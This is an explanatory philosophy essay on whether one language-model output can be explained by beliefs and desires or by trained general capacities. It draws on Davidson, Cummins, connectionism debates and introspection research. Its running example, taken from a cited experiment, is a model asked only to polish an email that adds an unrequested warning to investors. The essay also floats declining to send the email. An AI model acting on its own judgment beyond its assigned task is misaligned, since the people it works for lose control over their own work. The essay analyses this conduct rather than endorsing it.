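# Explaining what a language model did: beliefs and desires behind one output, or general capacities

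## What is being explained, and in what terms?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. When a chat assistant or coding agent that runs on such a model does something striking, people usually explain it as they would a colleague's behaviour, by saying what the model believed and wanted. Philosophers call this an intentional explanation, meaning one that cites what an agent believes, wants or intends. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that this is the standard way to explain the complex behaviour of people and animals. They add that anyone who denies that models have beliefs and desires faces the challenge of finding an equally powerful alternative.

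Critics of explaining an output by the beliefs and desires behind it say that people make up such explanations afterwards to fit the output, and that researchers should explain what a system can do in general. Philosophers of action and psychology debated this question about humans long before language models existed. Researchers can rerun a language model on the same input, whereas they can't put a person through the same moment twice. They can also read part of what happens inside the model, so they can now investigate some of the old questions by experiment.

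### One email, two explanations

This example is simplified from an experiment in *Why Did My Model Do That?* (Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, 2026), where the outcome varied between runs. A company asks a model to polish a fundraising email. Among the company's files, the model finds a legal review showing that the main client uses the product for mass surveillance. The draft email doesn't mention this. The model returns a better-written email with a new paragraph warning investors about the client.

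When a language model flags a problem in a draft, one explanation is that it believed the draft would mislead investors and wanted to prevent that. Another is that training has given it a general capacity to spot and flag problems in documents.

These answers differ in what they explain (the explanandum, in philosophers' terms) and in the vocabulary they use, though they sound like rivals. The answer about belief explains one output, meaning the text or action a model produces on one particular occasion. The answer about training explains something the model can do with documents of many kinds. The first is put in terms of beliefs and desires, and the second in terms of the products of training, which an engineer would go on to describe as parts and processes. Someone who prefers the answer about training might distrust talk of beliefs, think single outputs are a poor thing to explain, or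 both, and it is often hard to tell which.

### How a model produces an output

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program around the model then samples, drawing one token at random, with more probable tokens more likely to be drawn. It adds that token to the text, and the process repeats until the output is complete. A run is one complete execution of this process on a given prompt. Each draw changes the text used to compute the next probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can diverge, and the email may come back with a warning in one run but not in another.

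The model turns the incoming text into probabilities through a great deal of arithmetic, which involves two sets of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. The network computes the activations as it processes each input, so they differ from case to case. Many recent models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The model produces this text token by token like any other, and the answer then depends on it in the same way as on the rest of the preceding text.

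In the first of two broad training stages, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of human writing. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, partly in response to people's judgements of good and bad answers, until the model behaves as a helpful assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe pre-training as teaching a model to simulate many different characters, and post-training as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, the "it" in "it believed the draft would mislead investors" refers to something like a character that the network produces. Attributing a belief to such a thing is odd, though it may be defensible.

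### Beliefs and desires

Belief and desire are the two main examples of a propositional attitude, a state directed at a proposition, which is something a that-clause can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition. Two people can have different attitudes to the same proposition, as when one hopes that it will rain and the other fears that it will. To believe something, in this usage, is to take it to be the case. This requires no active reflection, and at any given moment people are not thinking about most of what they believe.

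The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the usual distinction between belief and desire. A belief is supposed to fit the world and is false if it does not, whereas a desire is satisfied only if the world comes to fit it. Together, beliefs and desires can predict and explain what someone does. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at the party, we can predict that Jay will stay away, and afterward the same two states explain the absence. Robert Cummins (2000), in *"How Does It Work?" vs. "What Are the Laws?"*, spells out the assumptions that normally go unspoken in such reasoning: beliefs are available as premises for inference, desires specify goals, and intentions are plans adopted to reach those goals.

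The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that, on the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This definition is too broad, because a woman with a tendency to stutter is disposed to act in a way that produces stuttering but has no desire to stutter. On a common revision, someone who desires a thing is disposed to take whatever actions they believe are likely to bring it about. The revision matters for language models because they have tics too. *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that in April 2026 the combined effects of two post-training processes left OpenAI's GPT models strangely obsessed with goblins. Like the stutter, a habit of bringing up goblins is not a desire to do so. By the same standard, if the model in the illustration wanted to keep investors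 from being deceived and could not add a warning to the body of the email, it should try another means, such as putting the warning in the subject line or declining to send the email.

The repaired definition of desire mentions belief, and definitions of belief tend to mention desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes such a pair from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On his definitions, people who desire something are disposed to do whatever would help to bring it about if their beliefs were true. People who believe something are disposed to do whatever would help to satisfy their desires if that belief and all their others were true. An observer therefore can't infer either one from behaviour without already knowing the other. This causes little trouble with a dog eyeing unattended food, because everyone knows what the dog wants and can work out from its movements what it believes. *Difficulties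 with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers of language models usually know neither the model's beliefs nor its desires. The warning in the email fits a belief that investors are uninformed and a wish to protect them, but it fits equally well with a belief that silence would amount to fraud and a wish to keep the company out of court.

### Capacities and dispositions

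A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt is soluble in water, which means roughly that it would dissolve if put in water, other things being equal. A grain that never gets wet is still soluble. A capacity is something a system can reliably do under suitable conditions, such as seeing depth, speaking a language or multiplying, whether or not it is doing it now. Cummins treats capacities as complex dispositions, and adds that for many of them even the conditions and responses are hard to specify. For example, nobody has a short formula for the capacity to understand Chinese like the one for solubility.

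People who measure AI systems draw a line that Cummins's usage leaves faint, between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call these capabilities and propensities and give each a formula. For a capability they use a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

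$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's level of ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, and $a$ sets how sharply success rises as ability overtakes difficulty. At $\theta = b$ the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. Propensities behave differently, since one can have too much of them. The formula for a propensity therefore multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling:

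$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and the curve peaks midway between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$ ($A$ scales the peak to 1). Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, an even chance of 30, and one chance in a hundred of 500. The middle option is worth most on average. Reckless and timid systems both miss it, though both may be able to calculate the averages. In their experiments, the two measures together predicted behaviour better than either alone.

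The "trained capacity to spot and flag problems" combines a capability and a propensity. Spotting the problem in the legal review is a capability. Mentioning it unasked, in an email meant to win over investors, is a propensity, and a model could have one without the other. Both are general, and neither can be inferred from a single observation, since one success can be an accident. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a regularity that becomes meaningful only over many structurally similar cases, and warns that one failed item may come from ambiguous wording or accidental instability in generation.

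### Four kinds of explanation

We can explain either of two things in either of two vocabularies, which makes four kinds of explanation. The table gives an example of each for the email.

| | Beliefs and desires | Parts and processes |
|---|---|---|
| One output | The model added this warning because it believed the draft would mislead investors and wanted to prevent that. | On this run, the passage about the client changed the activations in a way that made the opening words of a warning probable, and the sampling step drew them. |
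| A general capacity or tendency | The model flags hidden problems in documents of all sorts because it wants readers to know the facts and can tell which omissions would mislead them. | Training left the model able to pick out facts in one document, register their absence from another and write a caveat, and these simpler abilities work together. |

The two answers from the start of the illustration sit in opposite corners, top left and bottom right. The other two corners also contain explanations, though much of the argument about language models overlooks them. Cummins places Freudian theory at the bottom left, along with much of developmental, social and cognitive psychology, because they explain general patterns by beliefs, desires and intentions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, do something similar for machines. They infer a hidden belief, check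 how well it predicts a model's outputs, and find that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs. An engineer explaining why a particular bridge fell down is working at the top right. Explanations there don't have to make the event predictable. On Cummins's account, mechanics explains the swirling path of a falling leaf, although predicting that path would be hopeless. CSET's account of the goblins belongs at the bottom right, since it traces a general tendency to training without appealing to the models' desires.

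Moving between the columns is difficult for a reason Leibniz gave three centuries ago. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another but nothing that looked like a perception. Cummins calls this Leibniz's Gap. In a language model, the parts are activations. Researchers can sometimes link a pattern of activations to a recognisable concept, but Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, shows that this is still far from identifying an attitude. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if researchers could identify a complete proposition, the system might hold it as a goal, a belief or a mere supposition.

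One system can have several correct descriptions at different levels, covering what it computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical material it runs on. Shevlin (2026), in *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality*, uses this observation from the neuroscientist David Marr to answer critics who argue that because a model only predicts the next token, there is nothing left for beliefs and desires to explain. Describing a model in terms of matrix multiplication does not settle whether it has beliefs, just as describing how a person's neurons fire does not show that the person has none.

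The rows of the table are not fully distinct. Alvarez, in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, says the most common contemporary view is that desires are dispositional states. On that view, even the top-left explanation appeals to something general. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes from occurrent ones. A system has a dispositional attitude even while it is idle, as a sleeper still believes that Paris is the capital of France. An occurrent attitude is active at the time. In a neural network, dispositional attitudes would lie in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. A model might have a standing desire for investors to know the truth, even on runs where it says nothing about the client. To explain this warning by that desire, one has to add that the desire was active on this run and affected the output. The general explanation in the row below does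 not need that addition.

### Two charges

The first complaint against explanations like the one at the top left is that they are post hoc, meaning that someone constructs them after the act to fit it. Such an explanation can still be true, as a coroner's verdict can, but the worry is that it is too easy to construct. Suppose the model had polished the email and left out the warning. An observer could then have said that it believed disclosure was a matter for the company's management and wanted to do the job it had been given. Singh and colleagues found reasoning of this kind in the chains of thought of runs without a warning. Each story might be true of its own run. But if an observer could have found a plausible belief and desire whatever the model did, finding a plausible pair is weak evidence that this pair produced this output.

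The other charge concerns what is worth explaining. Cummins holds that the main things psychology has to explain are capacities, such as the capacity to plan or to learn a language, and that the subject is motivated by the wish to understand them. On this view, the interesting question about the email is how a model becomes able to notice an omission and object to it. Why it objected on one particular afternoon is a minor question and may have no good answer.

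The two charges are independent. Cummins lists explanation by belief, desire and intention among the accepted ways of doing psychology, and his objections to it, including Leibniz's Gap, are separate from his case for capacities. Someone could agree with him about capacities and still explain them by what the model wants. An engineer who doesn't use beliefs and desires as explanations can also ask why this email came back with a warning, and expect to find the answer in the activations.

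## Can a belief and a desire cause one particular act, and can anyone say which ones did?

The model's wish to inform investors explains the warning in the email only if the wish helped to produce it. In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers doubted that wishes produce actions even in people. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the rise and fall of these doubts, describes the prevailing view in 1963. On that view, someone who said that Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose was not saying that the decision caused him to kneel. Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" ended this consensus and is now the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

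### Having a reason and acting on it

According to Davidson, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind. He calls the attitude a pro attitude. The term covers duties, tastes and social conventions as well as desires, and even a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint. The attitude and the belief together make up the primary reason for the action.

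A primary reason explains an act only under some descriptions of it. Davidson imagines flipping a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerting a prowler. These are two descriptions of one act, but wanting light explains why he flipped the switch and not why he alerted the prowler. Likewise, the new paragraph in the email might breach a confidentiality agreement that the model never saw. A wish to inform investors would explain why the model warned them, but not why it breached the agreement.

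A reason can fit an act without being why the agent did it. In another of Davidson's examples, someone is poisoning Charles and wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either desire would be a reason to poison him, but perhaps only one moved the poisoner, who may sincerely name the wrong one. Since both reasons fit the act equally well, something other than fit must distinguish the one the poisoner acted on. Davidson's answer is that this reason caused the act, in the ordinary sense in which a rock causes a window to break. He therefore holds that someone acts for a reason only if they have a pro attitude and a belief that fit the act as described, and these caused the act.

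He has no proof of the second condition. He argues that the word "because" in "he did it because he wanted to" must mean something, that causation would give it a meaning, and that nobody has supplied a satisfactory alternative. The argument's strength therefore depends on how weak the rival accounts are. But it does show where a post hoc explanation can go wrong, because a belief and a desire can suit the email, and so meet the first condition, without meeting the second.

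### Reasons as patterns

A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers Davidson was answering, discusses a driver who raises an arm before a turn. When we learn that the driver was signalling, we understand the movement because we can place it among the rules and habits of driving. Melden thought causes were irrelevant to this kind of understanding. More recently, Julia Tanney has defended the same idea, that citing a reason makes an act intelligible by placing it in a pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related view, that we explain an act by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible to the agent. It adds that the causal view is still dominant.

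Davidson grants that giving a reason redescribes the act and that the redescription helps, but he denies that this rules out the reason as a cause. People often redescribe events by their causes, as when they call an injury a burn. Knowing the circumstances of an act also doesn't settle which reason the person acted on. A driver who is approaching a turn, knows the rule and knows how to signal has a reason to raise an arm, but might have raised it to wave at a friend.

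Melden also challenged causal theorists to name the event that causes the action, since beliefs and desires are standing states. Davidson replies that at some moment the driver noticed the turn coming up. He adds that people readily cite states as causes, as when they say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. In the email case, the corresponding event would be the model processing the passage about surveillance in the legal review.

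Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, uses a thought experiment to argue against treating beliefs and desires as patterns in behaviour. Martian scientists control a robot's limbs and voice remotely, so well that nobody can tell its behaviour from a person's. An observer could make sense of everything the robot does, and predict it, by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Yet the robot has no beliefs and desires of its own that cause its behaviour. If that is right, an observer can make complete sense of behaviour and still be wrong about why it happened.

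Someone who holds that beliefs and desires are patterns in behavior can reply that the example includes too little of the poisoner's behavior. A poisoner who wanted only to spare Charles pain would welcome a cure, and one who wanted him gone would not, so it makes sense to check whether the poisoner's other conduct fits one motive better. Daniel Dennett and his critics disagree about whether such conduct is evidence of a separate inner cause or is all there is to having the desire.

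### Causes without laws of psychology

Another objection to Davidson is that causes require laws. If a rock breaks a window, similar rocks will break similar windows, but someone who gives in to a threat today may stand firm tomorrow. Davidson agrees that no strict laws link reasons to actions and thinks none ever will. The reason people cite afterwards was often one of several considerations at the time, and no rule about a single desire can predict whether it will outweigh the others.

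Donald Davidson denies that we need a predictive law to support a causal claim. A witness can be certain that a rock broke a window without being able to say which blows will break which panes. Davidson finds an ambiguity in David Hume's idea that causes involve laws. "A caused B" might imply a law in the terms used to describe A and B, or only that some law covers the two events under some description. Suppose that a hurricane reported on Tuesday causes a catastrophe reported on Wednesday. There is no law about events reported on Tuesday, and no precise law about hurricanes and catastrophes. A physicist who wanted precision would describe both events in other terms. In the same way, a belief and a desire can cause an act even if the law that covers the case mentions only neurons or chemistry. Davidson later developed this idea into anomalous monism, the theory that mental events are also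 physical events, and that strict laws cover them under their physical descriptions but never under their mental ones.

A language model fits this picture fairly well. It computes a set of probabilities from the prompt by exact arithmetic, while a generalisation such as "models that find damaging facts report them" has many exceptions. On Davidson's view, a belief could still have caused the warning on a run where one appeared, but the exceptions leave an observer with little evidence that it did. A witness can watch a rock go through a window, and Davidson thinks people usually know their own reasons without evidence, but nobody can simply assume that either kind of knowledge is available for a language model.

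### The climber's hands

A belief and a desire can give an agent a reason for an act, and even cause it, without the agent acting for that reason. Speaks (2004), in notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes a case from one of Davidson's later essays. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening the grip would do this. This belief and desire are so unnerving that the climber's hands slacken, although the climber never chose to let go. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

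The natural repair is to require that the reason cause the act in the right way, but the right way is hard to specify. Davidson warned in 1963 that his two conditions were not jointly sufficient, and by the time he collected the essays he had given up hope of stating sufficient ones. Speaks describes two responses. The modest one leaves the details to science, much as a philosopher might say that seeing a tree requires the tree to cause the experience in the right way, and leave the rest to vision scientists. Speaks asks whether this makes Davidson's "because" any clearer than his opponents'. The less modest response requires the reason to keep guiding the movement in a simple bodily act, and the result to come about according to the agent's plan in a more complex one.

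A belief and a desire could cause a model's output without being its reason for producing it, just as a climber's wish to let go of his partner could unnerve him so much that his hands slacken. Suppose the passage about surveillance so dominates the activations that a stray sentence about the client turns up in the email, unfinished and where no investor would notice it. Even if a matching belief and desire had caused that sentence, the model would not have given a warning for a reason. A paragraph that keeps to its point over a hundred tokens, each sampled separately, looks more like the product of guidance.

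### Clouseau's inference

Davidson assumes that there is a fact about which desire moved the poisoner. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, describe what a mind must be like for there to be such a fact. They argue that everyday explanation assumes what they call propositional modularity, which has three parts. Beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, so it makes sense to speak of gaining or losing one at a time. They are semantically interpretable, meaning that each has a content that a that-clause can state. They also help cause further beliefs and desires and, in the end, behaviour.

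In one of their examples, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. Egan thinks this is slightly too strong, because anyone who forgets one fact also loses some others that depend on it, but she accepts the general idea. In another example, Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do both at her office. She goes to the office. People assume that either desire, or both, might have caused her to go, and that it is an empirical question which did.

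The same assumption applies to reasoning. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used both beliefs to reach this conclusion or only one, even though he holds both. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, calls this assumption the principle of individual efficacy. Under this principle, it normally makes sense to ask whether a particular belief contributed to a particular piece of thinking, and the question normally has a definite answer.

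The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to tell which beliefs caused an act without inspecting the machinery that produced it. His test counts a belief as a cause if the person would not have acted as they did without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. Stich shows that the test fails for Clouseau. Suppose the belief about the train caused his conclusion. Without it, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly rule out the belief about the train. Experimenters who delete one fact from a model's prompt and get the same output have the same problem, because the model may then have relied on another fact.

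### A network with no place for a single belief

Ramsey and colleagues then describe a system for which, they argue, questions like the one about Clouseau have no clear meaning. The system, which they call Network A, is a connectionist network, in which simple units pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. It is an early and very small relative of the networks inside language models, with 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. It only classifies short sentences as true or false. Each sentence enters as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for what the animal has, as in these four examples.

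| Sentence | Animal | Feature | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have gills | 11110000 | 00000011 | true |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | false |

Each hidden unit multiplies every input by the weight of the connection from it, adds up the results together with a constant of its own (its bias), and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1. The output unit does the same with the four hidden values. In the form usual for such networks,

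$$h_j = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_{ij}x_i\Big), \qquad y = \sigma\Big(c + \sum_{j=1}^{4} v_j h_j\Big).$$

The $x_i$ are the inputs, the $h_j$ are the activations of the hidden units, and $y$ is the output, which counts as "true" near 1 and "false" near 0. The weights are $w_{ij}$ and $v_j$, the biases are $b_j$ and $c$, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for capabilities. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases, which together store everything it has learned.

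Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones by back-propagation, which calculates how much each weight and bias contributed to an error and adjusts them all to reduce it. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

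Nobody can point to the part of those 73 numbers that stores the fact that dogs have fur. Each sentence depends on many weights, each of which also helps with many other sentences. Older models of memory represented facts as labelled nodes joined by links, so a researcher could delete one fact without changing the rest, or check whether a particular search had passed through it. To show the contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B on the same sixteen sentences plus "fish have eggs". The two sets of weights differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the added fact. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular fact stored in this way played a causal role in an answer. The possible networks that store the fact about dogs and fur also share no feature that a theory of weights and units could describe.

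They conclude that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They do not claim that human memory does work like Network A.

Chalmers suggests that a network's standing attitudes lie in its weights and its active ones in its activations. Ramsey and colleagues had already considered two similar ideas and objected to both. The first identifies a belief with a pattern of activation, such as the distinctive set of values that Network A's four hidden units take when it receives "dogs have fur". They object that such a pattern is gone with the next input, whereas people go on believing for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. The second identifies the belief with a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Such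 a disposition lasts long enough, but all these dispositions rest on the same weights, and they see no way to say that one of them contributed to an answer while another did not.

The network might store its facts separately in a code nobody has noticed, much as a word processor can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses and still delete it without affecting other text. Ramsey and colleagues concede that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to their critics to show that one is likely. Researchers have since begun looking for such separable states inside language models.

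### Shared storage, separate causes

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, attack the argument's assumption, as they read it, that when the units and connections that encode one fact are active, every other fact encoded in them is active too. Their counterexample is a small network that, in Egan's description, stores its representations in a distributed way, yet allows a single representation to be added or deleted. The rejoinder was that no feature of their network is truly distributed and also acts separately.

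Network A counts against the strongest form of the assumption. The code for "dogs have fur" sets eight of the sixteen input units to zero, so half of the 64 connections into the hidden units carry nothing for that sentence, whatever their weights. These include all the connections from the third and fourth input units, which are active only for sentences about fish. Knowledge about fish can therefore go partly unused while the network processes a sentence about dogs. This is much less separation than there is between Clouseau's two beliefs, since many of the connections used for "dogs have fur" are also used for "dogs have paws". Network A is also a poor stand-in for Clouseau because it never moves from one stored fact to another, so it makes no inferences whose premises anyone could try to identify.

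Egan finds a missing step earlier in the argument. Ramsey and colleagues infer that the representation of a given fact plays no causal role because no separate part of the network represents that fact. This follows only if a cause must be a separate part, and they give no argument that it must. Egan argues that geneticists are right to say the sickle-cell gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, even if the structure that makes up the gene is an arbitrary assortment in biochemical terms. The example fits poorly, because biochemists have known since the 1950s which single amino acid the mutation changes. But the principle that a cause need not be a unit in a lower-level science still holds, since a traffic jam can make someone late for work although the laws of mechanics contain no term for jams.

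Egan also denies that people who talk about beliefs in the ordinary way are committed to any view about the machinery behind them. By the age of six or seven, children explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, and no evidence suggests that these children have a view about how beliefs are stored. Adults largely agree on what others believe, even though they have no idea, or very different ideas, about what beliefs are made of. Egan concludes that to ascribe a belief is to ascribe an internal state with a content and a causal role, whatever realises that state. On this minimal reading, Network A does not threaten the existence of beliefs.

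Egan shows that a scattered state can be a cause, but scattering may still make it impossible to say which belief caused a single act. If Clouseau reached his conclusion because of his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel, something must differ between occasions when the first belief is at work and occasions when the second is. That difference can be untidy. But if the two beliefs overlapped so completely that no difference in activity ever corresponded to using one rather than the other, there would be no fact about which one led him to the conclusion. Neither a philosophical argument nor a toy network can settle in advance whether a given system is like that.

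Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, goes further than Egan and presents Ramsey and colleagues with a dilemma. If everyday explanation assumes only that some machinery underlies beliefs, the assumption is too weak for any network to refute. If it assumes machinery that manipulates sentence-like structures piece by piece, a network could refute it, but people who explain one another's behaviour assume no such thing. It can be perfectly good to say that David believes the sand is hot, whether David speaks another language, is a small child or is a chimpanzee. When a woman glances once at the sea, we can say that she saw the boat, saw that it was a boat or saw that it was approaching, and nobody supposes that she has a separate visual mechanism for each. Bogdan thinks such explanations succeed partly because they don't depend on any particular mechanism.

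He also suggests that when people give beliefs causal roles, they may not mean to describe the actual causal paths in the mind. When someone predicts that David will stay off the beach because he believes the sand is hot, they may be relying on experience of how people react to hot sand, with only a vague assumption that some cause connects David's mental state to his behavior. That is plausible for David, who has one obvious reason, but much less plausible for the poisoner, because people who ask whether greed or pity was behind a killing want to know which of the two caused it, and a vague assumption that there was some cause doesn't answer that.

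### Which belief about the beer?

Representationalism and dispositionalism differ on what there is to find when someone asks which belief explains an act. Representationalists hold that believing something is having an internal state with that content which plays the right causal role, while dispositionalists hold that it is having the matching pattern of dispositions. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, illustrates the dispositionalist view with the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Having this belief consists partly in being disposed to go to the fridge when one wants a beer, and to feel surprise if one opens it and finds none.

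Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that representationalists face a Problem of Causal Specification. Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, but also that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, that at least three bottles are left, and that there is some cheap beer in the usual place. If such contents can vary in nine independent respects, with ten possibilities for each, there are $10^9$ of them, and Cynthia would readily assent to any one. A strict representationalist must say that some exact number of these billion representations, whether one or 814,406, became active and caused her to go to the kitchen. Schwitzgebel thinks this is absurd. In his view, her walk has no single precisely correct explanation of this kind, just as the First World War has no single cause that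 one true sentence could state.

A representationalist might replace the billion sentences with one rich representation, such as a mental map of the fridge with the bottles marked on it. Schwitzgebel replies that Cynthia could use only some aspects of such an elaborate map in deciding to get up, so the same problem returns when we ask which ones she used. He prefers to think of ascribing a belief as sketching the outline of a complicated figure. Several sketches of the same figure can be good, at different levels of detail. Some mechanism certainly makes Cynthia get up, but it doesn't need any particular layout for "she believes there is beer in the fridge" to be true.

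Cynthia's case is less damaging to Davidson than it may look. Her billion beliefs are near-paraphrases of one another, whereas Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train concern different things, and so do the poisoner's two desires. Even if there is no fact about which wording of the beer belief was active, it could still be a fact that Cynthia went for the beer and not to get away from her roommate. In the case of the email, it would likewise be pedantic to insist on a choice between the belief that investors had not heard about the client and the belief that the draft left the client out. But a wish to protect investors and a wish to keep the company out of court are different motives, and someone deciding whether to trust the model with other documents would want to know which one the model acted on.

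Dispositionalism has its own difficulty identifying which belief Clouseau acted on. He had two dispositions throughout, one to reason from the closed hotel and one to reason from the missing train, so listing them does not reveal which one he exercised. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether dispositions cause the behaviour that manifests them. A dispositionalist can point to some event that triggered one disposition and not the other, such as a glimpse of a timetable. But if that event took place in Clouseau's head, describing it means making a claim about his inner structure, on which the theory was supposed to be neutral.

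### The case for stored representations

Defenders of representationalism argue that a disposition to act needs a mental event to set it off, just as a fragile glass breaks only when something strikes it. The obvious candidate, they say, is the activation of a stored representation. They add that some experimental results depend on how people represent a fact as well as on which fact it is. In a card-sorting study from the 1950s, people told to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions select the same cards. The delay makes sense if the second group holds its task in mind in a form that contains two negations, but it is hard to see why a bare disposition to sort those cards should be slow.

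They also think experiments can answer some of the questions raised by the list of near-identical beliefs. A person who knows that there are eight planets will assent to "there are fewer than 127 planets", but should take slightly longer to do so if they have stored only the first belief and must infer the second. By the same reasoning, most of Cynthia's billion beliefs would be things she could quickly infer from the far fewer beliefs she actually has. Inference itself seems to operate on stored forms. In one experiment, people read a sentence such as "if there is a 3 then there is an 8", and the experimenters then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. This sped up their responses to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not speed up responses to a 3, so the effect ran only from the "if" part of the sentence to the "then" part.

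These findings make it likely that people have separate internal states with contents and causal powers, which is most of what Davidson needs and what Ramsey and colleagues thought a network might lack. But response-time differences of this size appear only in averages over many trials, so they support a general claim about how people sort cards or draw conclusions but cannot show which state was active when Cynthia stood up. Representationalists also concede that a serious science of belief will show that many ordinary yes-or-no judgements about what people believe make no sense, because the mind stores, retrieves and uses representations in ways nobody would guess from conversation. One definite state may have sent Cynthia to the kitchen, but "she believed there was beer in the fridge" may describe it only roughly.

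## Are the reasons given for an act invented afterwards?

Someone who dismisses an explanation as post hoc may mean that it is false, that nobody could have used it to predict the act, or that many other explanations would fit equally well. These are separate faults, and an explanation thought of after the act need not have any of them.

An explanation can be true even if it is given after the event, as when investigators find a cracked fan blade in the wreckage of a plane and correctly blame it for the crash. Explanations given in advance can also be false. A voter may say before an election that she will support a candidate because of his tax policy, then vote for him, and be wrong about why she supported him.

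Even an engineer who had seen the crack could not have said on which flight the blade would fail. Davidson's witness to the broken window is in the same position, and in neither case does this cast doubt on the cause. An explanation given afterwards can still be used to predict other cases. If the investigators blame a fault in manufacture, they should expect cracks in other blades from the same batch. An explanation of the warning in the email should likewise imply something about how the model would handle other emails, and if it doesn't, it is hard to check.

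Whether rival explanations fit equally well depends on the evidence. Let $E$ be the warning in the email, $H_1$ the hypothesis that the model wanted to protect investors, and $H_2$ the hypothesis that it wanted to keep the company out of court. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

If both wishes would make a warning equally likely, the first fraction on the right equals 1, and the warning gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis. This is true whether an observer thought of $H_1$ before or after the run, because the formula has no term for when a hypothesis was proposed.

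An explanation given after the act still needs a fair test, because whoever gives it can choose a story that fits what happened. The test must use something they did not know when they came up with the explanation, such as the result of another run of the model.

### Stockings, a shovel and swapped photographs

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenged the common assumption that people are the authorities on their own reasons. In one of their studies, shoppers inspected four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. When asked for their reasons, shoppers mentioned qualities such as the knit. None mentioned position, and almost all denied that it might have affected their choice when the experimenters asked directly.

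Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who give reasons for their actions often haven't observed what went on in their own minds. They rely instead on common ideas about why people act, such as that shoppers choose stockings for their quality. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence was that people who had only heard a situation described gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it. Researchers now make a similar comparison with language models, testing whether a model can explain its own behavior any better than another model can.

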